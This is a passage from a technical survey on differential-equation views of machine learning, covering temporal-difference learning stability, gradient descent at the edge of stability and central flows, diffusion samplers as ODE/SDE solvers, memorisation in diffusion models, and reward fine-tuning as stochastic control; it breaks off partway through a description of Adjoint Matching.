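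Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that this contrast is general for linear estimates. TD learning converges with probability one if the data come from the policy under evaluation. For the simple version above, the final error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with any weights, or ten times for γ = 0.9. For any other way of sampling the states, the method diverges on some problem. They also construct a nonlinear estimate that diverges even with data from the policy under evaluation, though they call it somewhat contrived. Deep reinforcement learning uses nonlinear estimates, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

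Any fix for this instability has to change the ODE. Sutton and colleagues do this by giving more weight to updates in states that the policy under evaluation would visit often. In the example, the two states get total weights of 0.5 and 9.5 instead of 0.5 each, and the ODE becomes dθ/dt = −3.4θ, which is stable.

The algorithm computes these weights from a running product, which can be extremely noisy. In the example, its average is 10 but its variance grows without limit. Infinite variance is common in off-policy methods that keep such running records, and it is the main reason Liu and colleagues wanted a theorem that does not require bounded variance. Gradient-TD methods change the average update in a different way, and *R-GTD* (2026) uses Borkar and Meyn's theorem to prove that a new version converges.

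### Gradient descent and the limit on its learning rate

Gradient descent updates the weights w by the rule w ← w − η·∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The matching ODE is gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Along gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², so it never rises. If the loss rises when a developer runs gradient descent on the full training set, the steps are too large.

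For the loss L = ½Sx², whose curvature is S, the gradient is Sx and each update multiplies x by 1 − ηS. This is the same update as in the cooling coffee example, with step size h = ηS, so the stability limit h = 2 becomes S = 2/η. If S is above this limit, x oscillates with growing amplitude.

With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) behaves like a separate x whose curvature is the corresponding eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, a learning rate of 0.09 gives multipliers of −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. At 0.11 the multipliers are −1.2 and 0.89, and gradient descent diverges.

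A small change in the learning rate stops this divergence, but no change in the learning rate stops it in the two-state example. A developer can therefore find the cause of a diverging run by repeating it with a tenth of the learning rate. If the new run also diverges, after about ten times as many updates, the fault lies in the differential equation, and the learning rule or the data have to change. If it converges, the discretisation caused the original divergence.

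### Training at the edge of stability

The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, so the sharpness changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on full training sets instead of random batches and found that training can succeed even when the sharpness doesn't stay below 2/η.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, for which the limit is 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and about 215 updates later the loss jumped. But training didn't diverge: the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit, while the loss went up and down from one update to the next and fell in the long run. When they cut the learning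 rate in another run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

The same pattern appeared in many architectures, including a transformer trained on text. With momentum, which carries part of the previous update into the next, the sharpness settled at the different limit that theory gives for that method. Why sharpness tends to rise is still unexplained.

For many of the networks, the weights closely followed gradient flow until the sharpness reached 2/η and then left it. The transformer did not follow gradient flow closely even before that point. Staying on gradient flow would also take a lot of computation. For VGG, an image classifier, sharpness along the flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 updates. With a learning rate of 0.16, gradient descent finished in 329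 updates. Those updates add up to 53 units of time, compared with 15 for the flow, so gradient descent was not just following the same path in larger steps.

These results are for full-batch training, which developers rarely use. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value one can calculate from the learning rate, although larger learning rates still lead training to less sharp regions.

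### Why the oscillations don't grow for ever

A two-weight example that Farid takes from earlier work shows how instability can move gradient descent to a minimum where it is stable. The loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero along a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂², so the valley is narrow where one weight is much larger than the other. Farid starts near w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4 with η = 0.95, where the curvature is 2.74 and the stability limit is 2.11. The loss rises tenfold in two updates, but the large steps also move the weights along the valley to a wider part, where they settle at a curvature of 2.01. Gradient flow from the same start would end at a minimum with a curvature of about 3.1, where gradient descent with this learning rate would be unstable.

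Alex Damian and colleagues found the general mechanism by expanding the loss to third order, one order further than usual. If the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction u, the gradient is approximately

∇L + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S,

with all quantities taken at the centre of the oscillation. The term x·S·u drives the oscillation and changes sign with x. The term ½x²·∇S doesn't change sign, so every update also takes a small step towards lower sharpness. The larger the oscillation, the stronger this effect.

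Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, rigorously analysed a simple function that shows the same behaviour and explained why its sharpness ends up just below 2/η. The evidence for real networks comes from experiments.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use this expansion to correct the differential equation. They give up on predicting each jump and describe the average path instead. Over a full oscillation x averages zero, so the term x·S·u drops out, but x² has a positive average σ². With one unit of time per update, the average path follows

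dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S).

They find σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, as it does in experiments. The oscillation must then exactly cancel the tendency of gradient flow to raise the sharpness, which gives

σ² = −2·(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

This amounts to removing from the gradient the part that would change the sharpness, so the weights move along the boundary of the stable region instead of crossing it. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. A more general version covers the case where several directions are at this limit at once.

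The central flow includes the lasting effect of finite steps, so it is not a continuous limit in the usual sense. As η goes to zero, the stability threshold 2/η becomes too high for the sharpness to reach, and only gradient flow remains. For a finite η, the learning rate sets the speed of the flow and also determines which regions the weights can enter. The loss never rises along the central flow, even though the actual loss fluctuates. The equation also predicts how much the oscillations raise the loss on average, which is σ²/η when there is one oscillating direction.

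Cohen and colleagues tested the equation on six architectures, including a residual network, an image transformer and a sequence transformer. In a run of the image transformer with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit around update 2,900. From then on, gradient flow drifted steadily away from the real weights, while the central flow stayed close to them. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. An earlier correction to gradient flow, a penalty on the squared gradient, helped slightly before the sharpness reached its limit but failed once it did.

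The match gets worse at large learning rates, after large spikes in training, and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. It is often worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. The derivation is informal, and the tests used small networks and datasets because solving the equation takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues also derived central flows for RMSProp, an optimiser related to Adam but without momentum, and found that RMSProp moves towards regions where it can take larger steps. They have not yet derived central flows for training with random batches or momentum, both of which are used to train large language models.

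### The edge in a small transformer

Farid measured the edge more closely in a transformer with a single block, trained on the full dataset with 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4 and three random seeds. With each seed, 48 of the learning rates worked. The sharpness ended at or above the limit in all 144 successful runs, exceeding it by 7% in the median run and by 21% at most. At the smallest learning rates the loss alternated almost perfectly between updates, and at larger ones it fluctuated irregularly. There was no sharp cutoff between learning rates that worked and those that failed. With one seed, training diverged at 1.68 but still worked at 2.47.

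In 26 of the runs, Farid also computed the six largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Between two and six of them were above 2/η at every update examined, yet the average curvature along the actual steps was within 0.2% of 2/η. A short calculation shows why for weights that alternate between two points. If the step from one point to the other is d, the gradient must be −d/η at the start and d/η at the end, so that the next update leads back. The gradient therefore changes by 2d/η over a step of d, so the average curvature along the step is exactly 2/η. The curvature in the sharpest direction at either point can be higher, because the weights don't move exactly along that direction.

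A sharpness above 2/η is therefore not by itself a sign that training is about to diverge. Farid's figures also differ from the central flow, in which no eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Part of the difference may arise because Cohen, Damian and colleagues computed eigenvalues midway between successive weights, while Farid computed them at the weights themselves.

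## Diffusion sampling as the numerical solution of a differential equation

A diffusion model takes its sampling steps after training, so a user can change their size without changing the weights, whereas the step size of gradient descent affects which weights a network ends up with. Researchers don't have to guess the continuous limit either, because the designers choose an equation that turns data into noise, and a theorem from 1982 gives the equation that turns noise back into data. The open questions are how well a network can learn the one unknown term in the second equation, and what happens if it learns that term too well.

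### The noising equation and its two reversals

The noising process is an SDE,

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dW,

which runs from the data at t = 0 to almost pure noise at t = T. The designer picks f and g, and neither has trainable parameters. One common choice shrinks the image while adding noise: f = −½β(t)·x and g = √β(t). Another leaves the image alone and only adds noise, so that f = 0.

Brian Anderson proved in 1982 that such a process, run backwards, is also an SDE:

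dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)²·s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dW, with t running from T down to 0,

where s is the score. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built a general theory of diffusion models on this result. They also gave an ODE that produces the same distribution without any noise along the way:

dx/dt = f(x, t) − ½g(t)²·s(x, t).

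The derivation is short in one dimension. Under the noising SDE, the density p of the data obeys

∂p/∂t = −∂(f·p)/∂x + ½g²·∂²p/∂x².

The score is the slope of log p, so ∂p/∂x = s·p, and the last term equals ∂(½g²·s·p)/∂x. The two terms then combine into

∂p/∂t = −∂[(f − ½g²·s)·p]/∂x,

which is the equation for particles that move at velocity f − ½g²·s with no randomness. The paths of the SDE are jagged and those of the ODE smooth, but at any given time the two sets of samples have the same distribution. The reverse SDE contains twice as much of the score because half of it undoes the original noise and the other half offsets the fresh noise that the sampler adds.

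Since f and g are known, the score is all that a network has to learn. It can do so by learning to remove noise. Suppose x is a clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ, and D(x, σ) is the guess at the clean image with the smallest average squared error. Then

s(x, σ) = (D(x, σ) − x)/σ².

To make a training example, one picks an image and a noise level and adds all the noise at once, because the sum of many small Gaussian perturbations is also Gaussian. Training therefore doesn't require solving the differential equation, whereas training a neural ODE requires running a solver at every update.

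### Two samplers that turned out to be discretisations

The sampler that made diffusion models popular, DDPM (2020), did not come from an SDE. Ho, Jain and Abbeel derived it from a chain of 1,000 random steps. With β for the small amount of noise added at one step, the noising and sampling rules are

new x = √(1 − β)·x + √β·(random draw),

new x = (x + β·s)/√(1 − β) + √β·(random draw).

For small β, √(1 − β) is about 1 − β/2 and 1/√(1 − β) is about 1 + β/2. Dropping terms in β² turns DDPM's noising rule into an Euler step of the noising SDE and its sampling rule into an Euler step of the reverse SDE. The largest β in DDPM is 0.02, where the exact factor 1/√(1 − β) is 1.0102 and the Euler factor 1 + β/2 is 1.0100. Song and colleagues also compared the scale and variance of the 1,000-step noising process with those of the SDE and found that they matched almost exactly.

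A thousand steps are slow. Generating 50,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels took DDPM about 20 hours on one graphics card, according to Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. They noticed that the training loss depends only on how much noise an image contains and not on the path by which the noise got there. The same trained network can therefore serve many samplers, including ones that skip most of the noise levels. Theirs, DDIM, estimates the clean image and then adds back a smaller amount of the estimated noise. Written for images that the noising process does not shrink, the rule is

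new x = x + (new σ − σ)·ε(x, σ), where ε = −σ·s is the estimated noise.

This is an Euler step for the ODE dx/dσ = ε, with the noise level σ as the time variable. Song, Meng and Ermon derived DDIM from probability theory but pointed out the similarity, and the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) now presents DDIM as an application of Euler's method. DDIM produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. Runs with different numbers of steps from the same starting noise also gave images with similar main features, as expected if they all approximate the same ODE path.

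### A Gaussian example

Suppose the data are single numbers from a standard bell curve, and the noising process only adds noise, until the noise variance v reaches 99. The total variance is then 1 + v, and the score is −x/(1 + v). With v as the time variable, f = 0 and g = 1, so the sampling ODE is

dx/dv = x/(2(1 + v)).

Its solutions grow in proportion to √(1 + v). Solving it from v = 99 back to v = 0 therefore multiplies every starting value by √(1/100) = 0.1, which turns a bell curve of standard deviation 10 into one of standard deviation 1.

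| Sampler | Starting value multiplied by | Standard deviation of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| One Euler step | 0.505 | 5.05 |
| Ten equal Euler steps | 0.199 | 1.99 |
| Ten Euler steps, each in proportion to the total variance | 0.130 | 1.30 |

With equal steps, most of the error comes from the last step, which reduces the total variance from 10.9 to 1 and multiplies x by 0.546, when the exact factor is 0.303. The first nine steps together are only about 10% off. In the last row of the table, each step cuts the total variance by 37% and multiplies x by 0.815 instead of the exact 0.794, so the error is spread evenly across the steps.

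The choice of time variable also affects the error. As a function of σ, the exact path is proportional to √(1 + σ²), which is almost a straight line while σ is large, and an Euler step follows a straight line exactly. If σ replaces v as the time variable and the noise levels stay the same, the first step multiplies x by 0.7941, compared with the exact factor of 0.7943. Most of the remaining error comes from the final step. A single DDIM step from the start multiplies x by 0.01, which puts every sample close to the average of the data, a blurred image in the case of photographs.

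Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, used σ as time for this reason and chose the noise levels

σ_i = (σ_max^(1/ρ) + (i/(N − 1))·(σ_min^(1/ρ) − σ_max^(1/ρ)))^ρ, followed by a last step to zero.

A larger ρ puts more steps at low noise. With their settings (ρ = 7, from σ = 80 down to 0.002), half the noise levels lie below σ = 2.5. They found that ρ = 3 made the numerical error about equal across steps, but values between 5 and 10 gave much better images, so errors near the end of sampling evidently harm image quality more. *Score-Optimal Diffusion Schedules* (2024) later computed schedules by optimisation and found a similar shape.

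The best schedule also depends on the number of steps. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) compares schedules by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. Lower is better. With three network evaluations per image, equal steps in a standard time variable scored 50.4 and equal steps in the logarithm of the noise level scored 88.4. With eight evaluations, the logarithmic schedule did better, scoring 4.7 against 7.6.

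Higher-order solvers are the other standard improvement. Heun's method needs two evaluations of the network per step, whereas Euler's needs one. These evaluations account for nearly all the computation, so a fair comparison keeps their number fixed. In the Gaussian example, with steps in proportion to the total variance, the overall multipliers are:

| Network evaluations | Euler | Heun | Exact |
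|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.107 | 0.098 | 0.1 |

Doubling the number of evaluations roughly halves Euler's error and cuts Heun's to about a quarter. At ten evaluations, Heun's method is no more accurate than Euler's. On real images, Karras and colleagues found that Heun's method needed considerably fewer evaluations than Euler's to reach the same FID. With 35 evaluations per image, their redesigned model reached an FID of 1.97 on CIFAR-10, a record at the time.

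### Why the continuous view works here

Karras and colleagues also lowered the FID of another group's 64 × 64 ImageNet model from 2.07 to 1.55 by changing only how it was sampled. Numerical analysis thus improved an already trained model at step sizes used in practice, so the model discretises an equation in the strongest of the three senses. Swapping solvers has since become routine. The weather model *GenCast* (2023) replaces Heun's method with another second-order solver and uses 20 noise levels, which require 39 network evaluations.

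This works because the network gives a rate of change at every noise level and a solver can evaluate it at any of them, whereas a trained transformer defines nothing between layer 12 and layer 13. Standard diffusion training also doesn't involve the solver, so the network can't come to depend on the solver's errors, as one of Sander and colleagues' residual networks came to depend on overshooting.

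The noising process has no trainable parts, so the ODE should map a given image to the same noise whichever network has learned the score. Song and colleagues trained two networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and found that they mapped the same images to nearly the same noise, coordinate by coordinate.

The SDE and the ODE give the same distribution if the score is exact and the steps are tiny, but in practice their results can differ. For a model whose noising process only adds noise, Song and colleagues obtained an FID of 4.79 with 1,000 steps of the reverse SDE and 15.41 with 1,000 steps of the ODE. Doubling the ODE's steps reduced its FID to 10.54. For a model that also shrinks the image, the scores were much closer, at 3.21 for the SDE and 3.59 for the ODE.

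Part of the explanation is that errors shrink faster under the SDE. In the Gaussian example, an early error shrinks to a tenth of its size by the end under the ODE, but to a hundredth under the SDE. However, the randomness forces the sampler to take relatively small steps, according to *Polynomial Speedup in Diffusion Models with the Multilevel Euler-Maruyama Method* (2026). Song and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a random, score-based correction after each ODE step. With 1,000 steps and 1,000 corrections, the FIDs fell to 3.51 and 3.06.

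### How many steps the theorems require

A sampler's error has three sources: it starts from pure noise instead of fully noised data, its score is inexact, and its steps are finite. If the steps were infinitely small, the KL divergence between the data and the SDE's samples would be at most

(KL divergence at the start) + ½ ∫ g(t)²·E‖ŝ − s‖² dt,

where ŝ is the learned score and E averages over noisy data. Training reduces this same squared error, which makes the bound unusually useful. Benton and colleagues proved in 2024 that N well-chosen steps add a term of order d/N for data with d coordinates, apart from logarithmic factors.

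The ODE is harder to analyse, because no fresh noise smooths out its errors. *The probability flow ODE is provably fast* (2023) adds a random corrector and shows that, for smooth data distributions, the number of steps then needs to grow only like √d. For the ODE alone, *Convergence Analysis of Probability Flow ODE for Score-based Generative Models* (2024) gives a bound of order

d^(3/4)·√δ + d·(d·h)^p,

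for score error δ, step size h and a solver of order p. The bound is on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A better solver reduces only the second term, so once the steps are small enough, only a better score helps.

The bounds are much better at describing how the error scales than how large it is. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a discretisation term of 0.1 in Benton and colleagues' bound would require about 30,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Karras and colleagues used 18. Real images probably occupy a set whose dimension is far lower than their number of pixels, and a good FID is also a weaker requirement than a small KL divergence.

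### From 250 steps to one

One Euler step would be exact if every sample moved in a straight line at constant speed. Flow matching, a popular way of training such models, pairs each data point x₀ with a random noise point x₁ and trains a network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from a point on the straight line between them. Many of these lines pass through any given point, and the network learns the average of their velocities, so the sampler's paths bend even though the training lines are straight.

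If the data and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution, for example, the exact sampler shrinks each starting value to 71% of its size and then expands it back to the original. A single Euler step instead sends every sample to zero, the average of the data. Ruthotto describes finding straight paths that end in the right distribution, without repeated training, as an open problem.

Most one-step generators avoid the problem by learning a path's endpoint instead of its velocity at each point. In the first Gaussian example, the velocity at v = 99 is 0.005x, but the average velocity over the whole path is 0.0091x. A network that has learned the average can cover the path in one exact step. MeanFlow and its improved version, iMF, learn this average velocity.

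The usual test is ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. *CrossFlow* (June 2026) compares its one-step generator with iMF and with DiT and SiT, two standard models that take 250 steps. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (May 2026) introduces W-Flow, which uses a differential equation during training to gradually move the distribution of generated images towards the data. FiST, described in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (September 2026), has the lowest FID of these models.

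| Model | Sampling steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 250 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 250 | 2.06 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1 | 1.72 |
| CrossFlow-XL | 1 | 1.62 |
| W-Flow, XL size | 1 | 1.29 |
| FiST | a few | 1.11 |

One-step models now outperform models that needed 250 steps a few years ago. The newer models also differ in training and in how they represent images, so the comparison isn't only about steps. The 250-step results also depend heavily on guidance, a technique that pushes each image towards its class and usually doubles the number of evaluations. Without guidance, SiT-XL/2 has an FID of 8.30, according to *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation* (2026). *Efficient Image Synthesis with Sphere Latent Encoder* (May 2026) still reported a lower FID for the strongest multi-step models than for its own few-step method, but those models used 500 evaluations per image.

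FID is an imperfect measure at this level, because noise too faint for people to see can make the score significantly worse. Song and colleagues therefore end every run with a pure denoising step. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) instead combines comparisons from 14 image-recognition networks into a measure on which real photographs score 1. The best earlier generator scored about 2.05, and the paper's one-step model scores 1.30, so even the best generators differ measurably from real photographs.

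The differential equation may still supply the training target for these generators, but they no longer sample by solving it numerically. A solver becomes more accurate as its steps get smaller, whereas the generator in *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026), trained for up to four steps, does not improve with more.

### What the equation leaves out

All the convergence bounds compare the learned score with the score of the true distribution. Training has only a finite set of images x₁, …, x_n, and the denoiser that minimises the training loss exactly is a weighted average of them:

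D(x, σ) = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/(2σ²)).

Suppose the training set consists of the two numbers −1 and 1. The formula then becomes D = tanh(x/σ²). At x = 0.5, it gives 0.12 for σ = 2, 0.46 for σ = 1 and 0.96 for σ = 0.5. As the noise falls, the denoiser's output approaches the nearer number, and the sample moves towards it, which brings the output closer still. Every path except the one that starts at exactly zero ends at −1 or 1. With real images, an exact score and an accurate solver would likewise produce only copies of training images.

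Large image models reproduce some of their training images, but most of their output is new. The new images must arise because the learned score differs from the exact score for the training set. The differential equation can't explain why these differences produce sensible pictures.

One explanation is that training ends before the network learns the exact score. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the number of training images, n. Copies began to appear only after about 300·n updates.

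| Training images | Good images from | Copies from about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 updates | 300,000 updates |
| 10,000 | 100,000 updates | 3,000,000 updates |

By the same figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images starts copying them before it generates good images. Copying still started later with larger training sets when every update used all the images, so the delay does not arise only because each image appears less often. Networks twice as wide began generating good images, and later began copying, in about half as many updates.

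To explain the two timescales, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simpler network in which only the last layer learns. For small learning rates, its training follows a linear ODE that they solved exactly. Each component of the error decays like e^(−λτ), where τ is training time and λ is the component's eigenvalue, so a component with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn. When the network has many more parameters than training images, the relevant eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. The large ones belong to the smooth part of the score, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and the small ones belong to the sharp details around individual images.

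The continuous view therefore helps to explain memorisation, but with time measured in training steps instead of noise levels. The experiments used plain gradient descent with momentum. Adam, which most developers use, showed the same two timescales on synthetic data with far fewer updates. The networks had at most 16 million parameters, so the figure of 300 updates per image shouldn't be applied to a commercial model.

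Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain how the network's architecture leads to new images. A convolutional network computes the score at each pixel from a surrounding patch (locality) and applies the same rule everywhere in the image (equivariance). The best possible score under these two restrictions has the same form as the exact score, but compares patches instead of whole images. Each part of a picture can therefore move towards a patch from a different training image, which produces a mosaic of training patches.

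The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the sampler can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The theory predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size at each noise level in trained networks, then compared the images that the formula and the network produced from the same starting noise. For residual networks on four sets of small images, the median r² (the share of the variation between pixels that the formula explains) was between 0.90 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, which is too small to keep the number of legs consistent across a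 garment.

Attention connects distant parts of an image, which violates the theory's assumption of locality. For a network with attention layers, the theory's predictions had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions from the exact score. Most large image generators rely on attention, so the theory is at best a partial account of them.

Two papers build on this work. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) looks for a description in which a few parameters summarise the training data. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to images whose pixels take only K values. An image of H × W pixels has K^(H·W) possible patterns, but with locality the model only has to match patches of w × w pixels, which have K^(w²). With two colours, a 28 × 28 image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible patterns, while a 3 × 3 patch has 512. As the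 patch grows to cover the whole image, the model goes back to memorising the training images.

The two explanations may be compatible. Kamb and Ganguli's residual networks are necessarily local, because they can use at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 image at once. Their U-Net can in principle use the whole image, so its locality must come partly from training. Bonnaire and colleagues also used U-Nets, which memorised small training sets when trained for long enough. Perhaps a U-Net first learns a local rule and only later the long-range details that identify individual images. If so, the patches it effectively uses should grow shortly before it first produces copies of training images.

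## A diffusion model as a control problem, and steering it towards a reward

The drift that the network adds in a diffusion sampler can be seen as a control that steers random noise towards a realistic image. Berner, Richter and Ullrich (2022), in *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling*, identify the control problem that the exact score solves. This explains the usual training loss without changing it. The control view is more useful in practice when a developer wants to steer a trained model towards a reward, such as a prediction of which images people will like.

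### The score as an optimal control

The density p of the noisy data obeys an equation from the previous section,

∂p/∂t = −∂(f·p)/∂x + ½g²·∂²p/∂x²,

where f and g are the drift and noise strength of the noising process. Let V = −log p, which is large where noisy data are rare. Substituting p = e^(−V) gives

∂V/∂t = ½g²·V″ − ½g²·(V′)² − f·V′ + f′,

with primes for derivatives in x. The squared term is the link to control, because −½g²·(V′)² is the lowest value that ½u² + g·u·V′ can take for any number u. The equation is therefore the same as

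∂V/∂t = minimum over u of [ ½u² + f′ + (g·u − f)·V′ ] + ½g²·V″.

This is an HJB equation in which t is the time the sampler has left. The state moves with drift g·u − f and noise g. The running cost is ½u² + f′, and the final cost is minus the log-density of the real data, so ending at an improbable image has a high final cost. The optimal control is u = −g·V′ = g·s, the score times the noise level. With this control, the drift becomes g²·s − f, the same as in the reverse SDE.

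For the Gaussian example of the previous section, with noise variance v, V is x²/(2(1 + v)) plus a term that doesn't depend on x. *Generative Modelling with Tensor Train approximations of Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman equations* (2024) points out that a quadratic V of this kind comes from a Riccati equation, the standard tool for control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Any other control costs more than the optimal one, and the excess is

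½ E ∫ ‖u − g·s‖² dt,

where E averages over the paths that the sampler takes under u. The excess is also the KL divergence between the paths under u and the paths under the optimal control. In the Gaussian example, suppose the learned score is 10% too weak at every noise level. The samples then have variance 1.24 instead of 1, and the excess cost is 0.027.

A developer can't minimise this cost directly, because computing the final cost requires the density of real images, which nobody knows. But example images are available, and averaging the same squared error over their noising paths instead of the sampling paths gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction (0.023 in the example). This average is also the score-error term in the previous section's convergence bound.

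The exact score s is still unknown, but −(noise added)/σ² can stand in for it, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Since s is the average of this quantity over all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, the replacement changes the average squared error only by a constant. The loss becomes

½ E ∫ g²·‖ŝ + (noise added)/σ²‖² dt,

where ŝ is the learned score. This is the ordinary denoising objective with a particular weight on each noise level. The network, the examples and the best possible score all stay the same.

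Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the control view yields new algorithms only if the target density is known up to a constant factor. This is common in physics and statistics, where a formula gives the relative probability of each state but no samples are available. Their algorithm for this case simulates the controlled process and minimises its cost. It gave more accurate estimates than an earlier control-based sampler on all three test problems and also did well on a 50-dimensional distribution with 32 separate clusters. Images are different because there are plenty of samples but no formula for the density.

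### Steering a trained model

Let b be the drift of a pretrained sampler, with time now running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. Fine-tuning adds a control u:

dx = [b(x, t) + σ(t)·u(x, t)] dt + σ(t) dW.

The aim is to maximise

E[r(x₁)] − (λ/2)·E ∫ ‖u‖² dt,

where r is the reward for the finished image x₁ and λ sets the price of departing from the original model. This is KL-regularised control. In a step of length h, the control shifts the mean by σ·u·h, while the noise has variance σ²·h. Two bell curves with equal variance have a KL divergence of (difference in means)²/(2 × variance), which here is ½u²·h. Adding up the steps shows that the penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the steered and the original paths. Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, set up the problem for a sampler with finitely many steps and prove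 that it has exactly one optimum if λ is large enough.

If one could choose the distribution q of finished images freely, the best choice would have a simple form. For the original density p, define p* = p·exp(r/λ)/Z, where Z makes the total probability 1. Then

E_q[r] − λ·KL(q‖p) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(q‖p*).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p*. The target is therefore the original density times exp(reward/λ), rescaled. If the original outputs x follow a standard bell curve and the reward is x, then with λ = 1 the target is a bell curve with mean 1 and the same variance. Halving λ moves the mean to 2.

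The exponential also simplifies the HJB equation. If V is now the best obtainable reward minus penalty, then F = exp(V/λ) satisfies

∂F/∂t + b·F′ + ½σ²·F″ = 0,

which is linear and contains no maximum. Its solution F(x, t) is the average of exp(r/λ) over runs of the original, unsteered model that start from x at time t. The best control is u = σ·(log F)′, so in principle one can find the best way to steer a model by running it without steering.

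Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, start from the discrete version, a linearly solvable Markov decision process. In this kind of problem, which Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2006, the agent picks the probabilities of the next state directly and pays for each departure from a default. With a KL penalty and a reward only at the end, the best probabilities are

p*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x)·F(x′)/F(x).

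Even when p(x′ | x) is a bell curve, p*(x′ | x) usually isn't, and sampling from it can take a lot of computation. Over a very small step, though, log F is almost a straight line, and multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line only shifts its mean. So in the continuous limit, optimal steering only requires adding a drift.

### The bias from the initial noise

In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) show that a controlled process generally does not produce the target distribution p*. The control acts only after sampling begins, so it can't change the distribution of the initial noise.

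Suppose the initial noise determines half the output's variance in the example above. The output is then m + e, where m comes from the initial noise, e comes from noise added during sampling, and each has variance ½. For a given m, the original outputs have mean m and variance ½. Multiplying their density by exp(x) raises the mean by the variance, to m + ½. Since m still averages zero, the steered outputs have mean ½ instead of the target mean of 1. The target distribution also favours runs with a high m, which would add the other ½.

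An ODE sampler is the extreme case. The initial noise fixes the whole output, σ is zero, and this form of steering does nothing at all. Earlier researchers had proposed training a second model to choose the initial noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead add so much noise early in sampling that the finished image no longer depends on where the run started. For a flow model whose noisy images are (1 − t)·noise + t·image, this memoryless schedule is

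σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

It is 198 at t = 0.01, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0.02 at t = 0.99. With this schedule, the sampler is the exact reverse of a noising process. The final noise in that process is independent of the original image, so the sampler's final image is independent of its initial noise.

The continuous limit of DDPM's sampler is already memoryless, but flow models and DDIM usually run without added noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with the memoryless schedule can then use any other schedule, including zero noise, which gives an ODE, and still sample from p*. No other schedule in the family they study allows this. The proof assumes continuous time and a perfectly trained original model, and in practice they had to alter the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero at t = 0.

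### Regression in place of reinforcement learning

The remaining task is to find the control. The obvious way is to differentiate the total cost through the whole simulated path, but researchers have often found this unstable. Adjoint Matching turns the task into a regression, repeating these steps:

1. Run the current model with the memoryless schedule and record the path.
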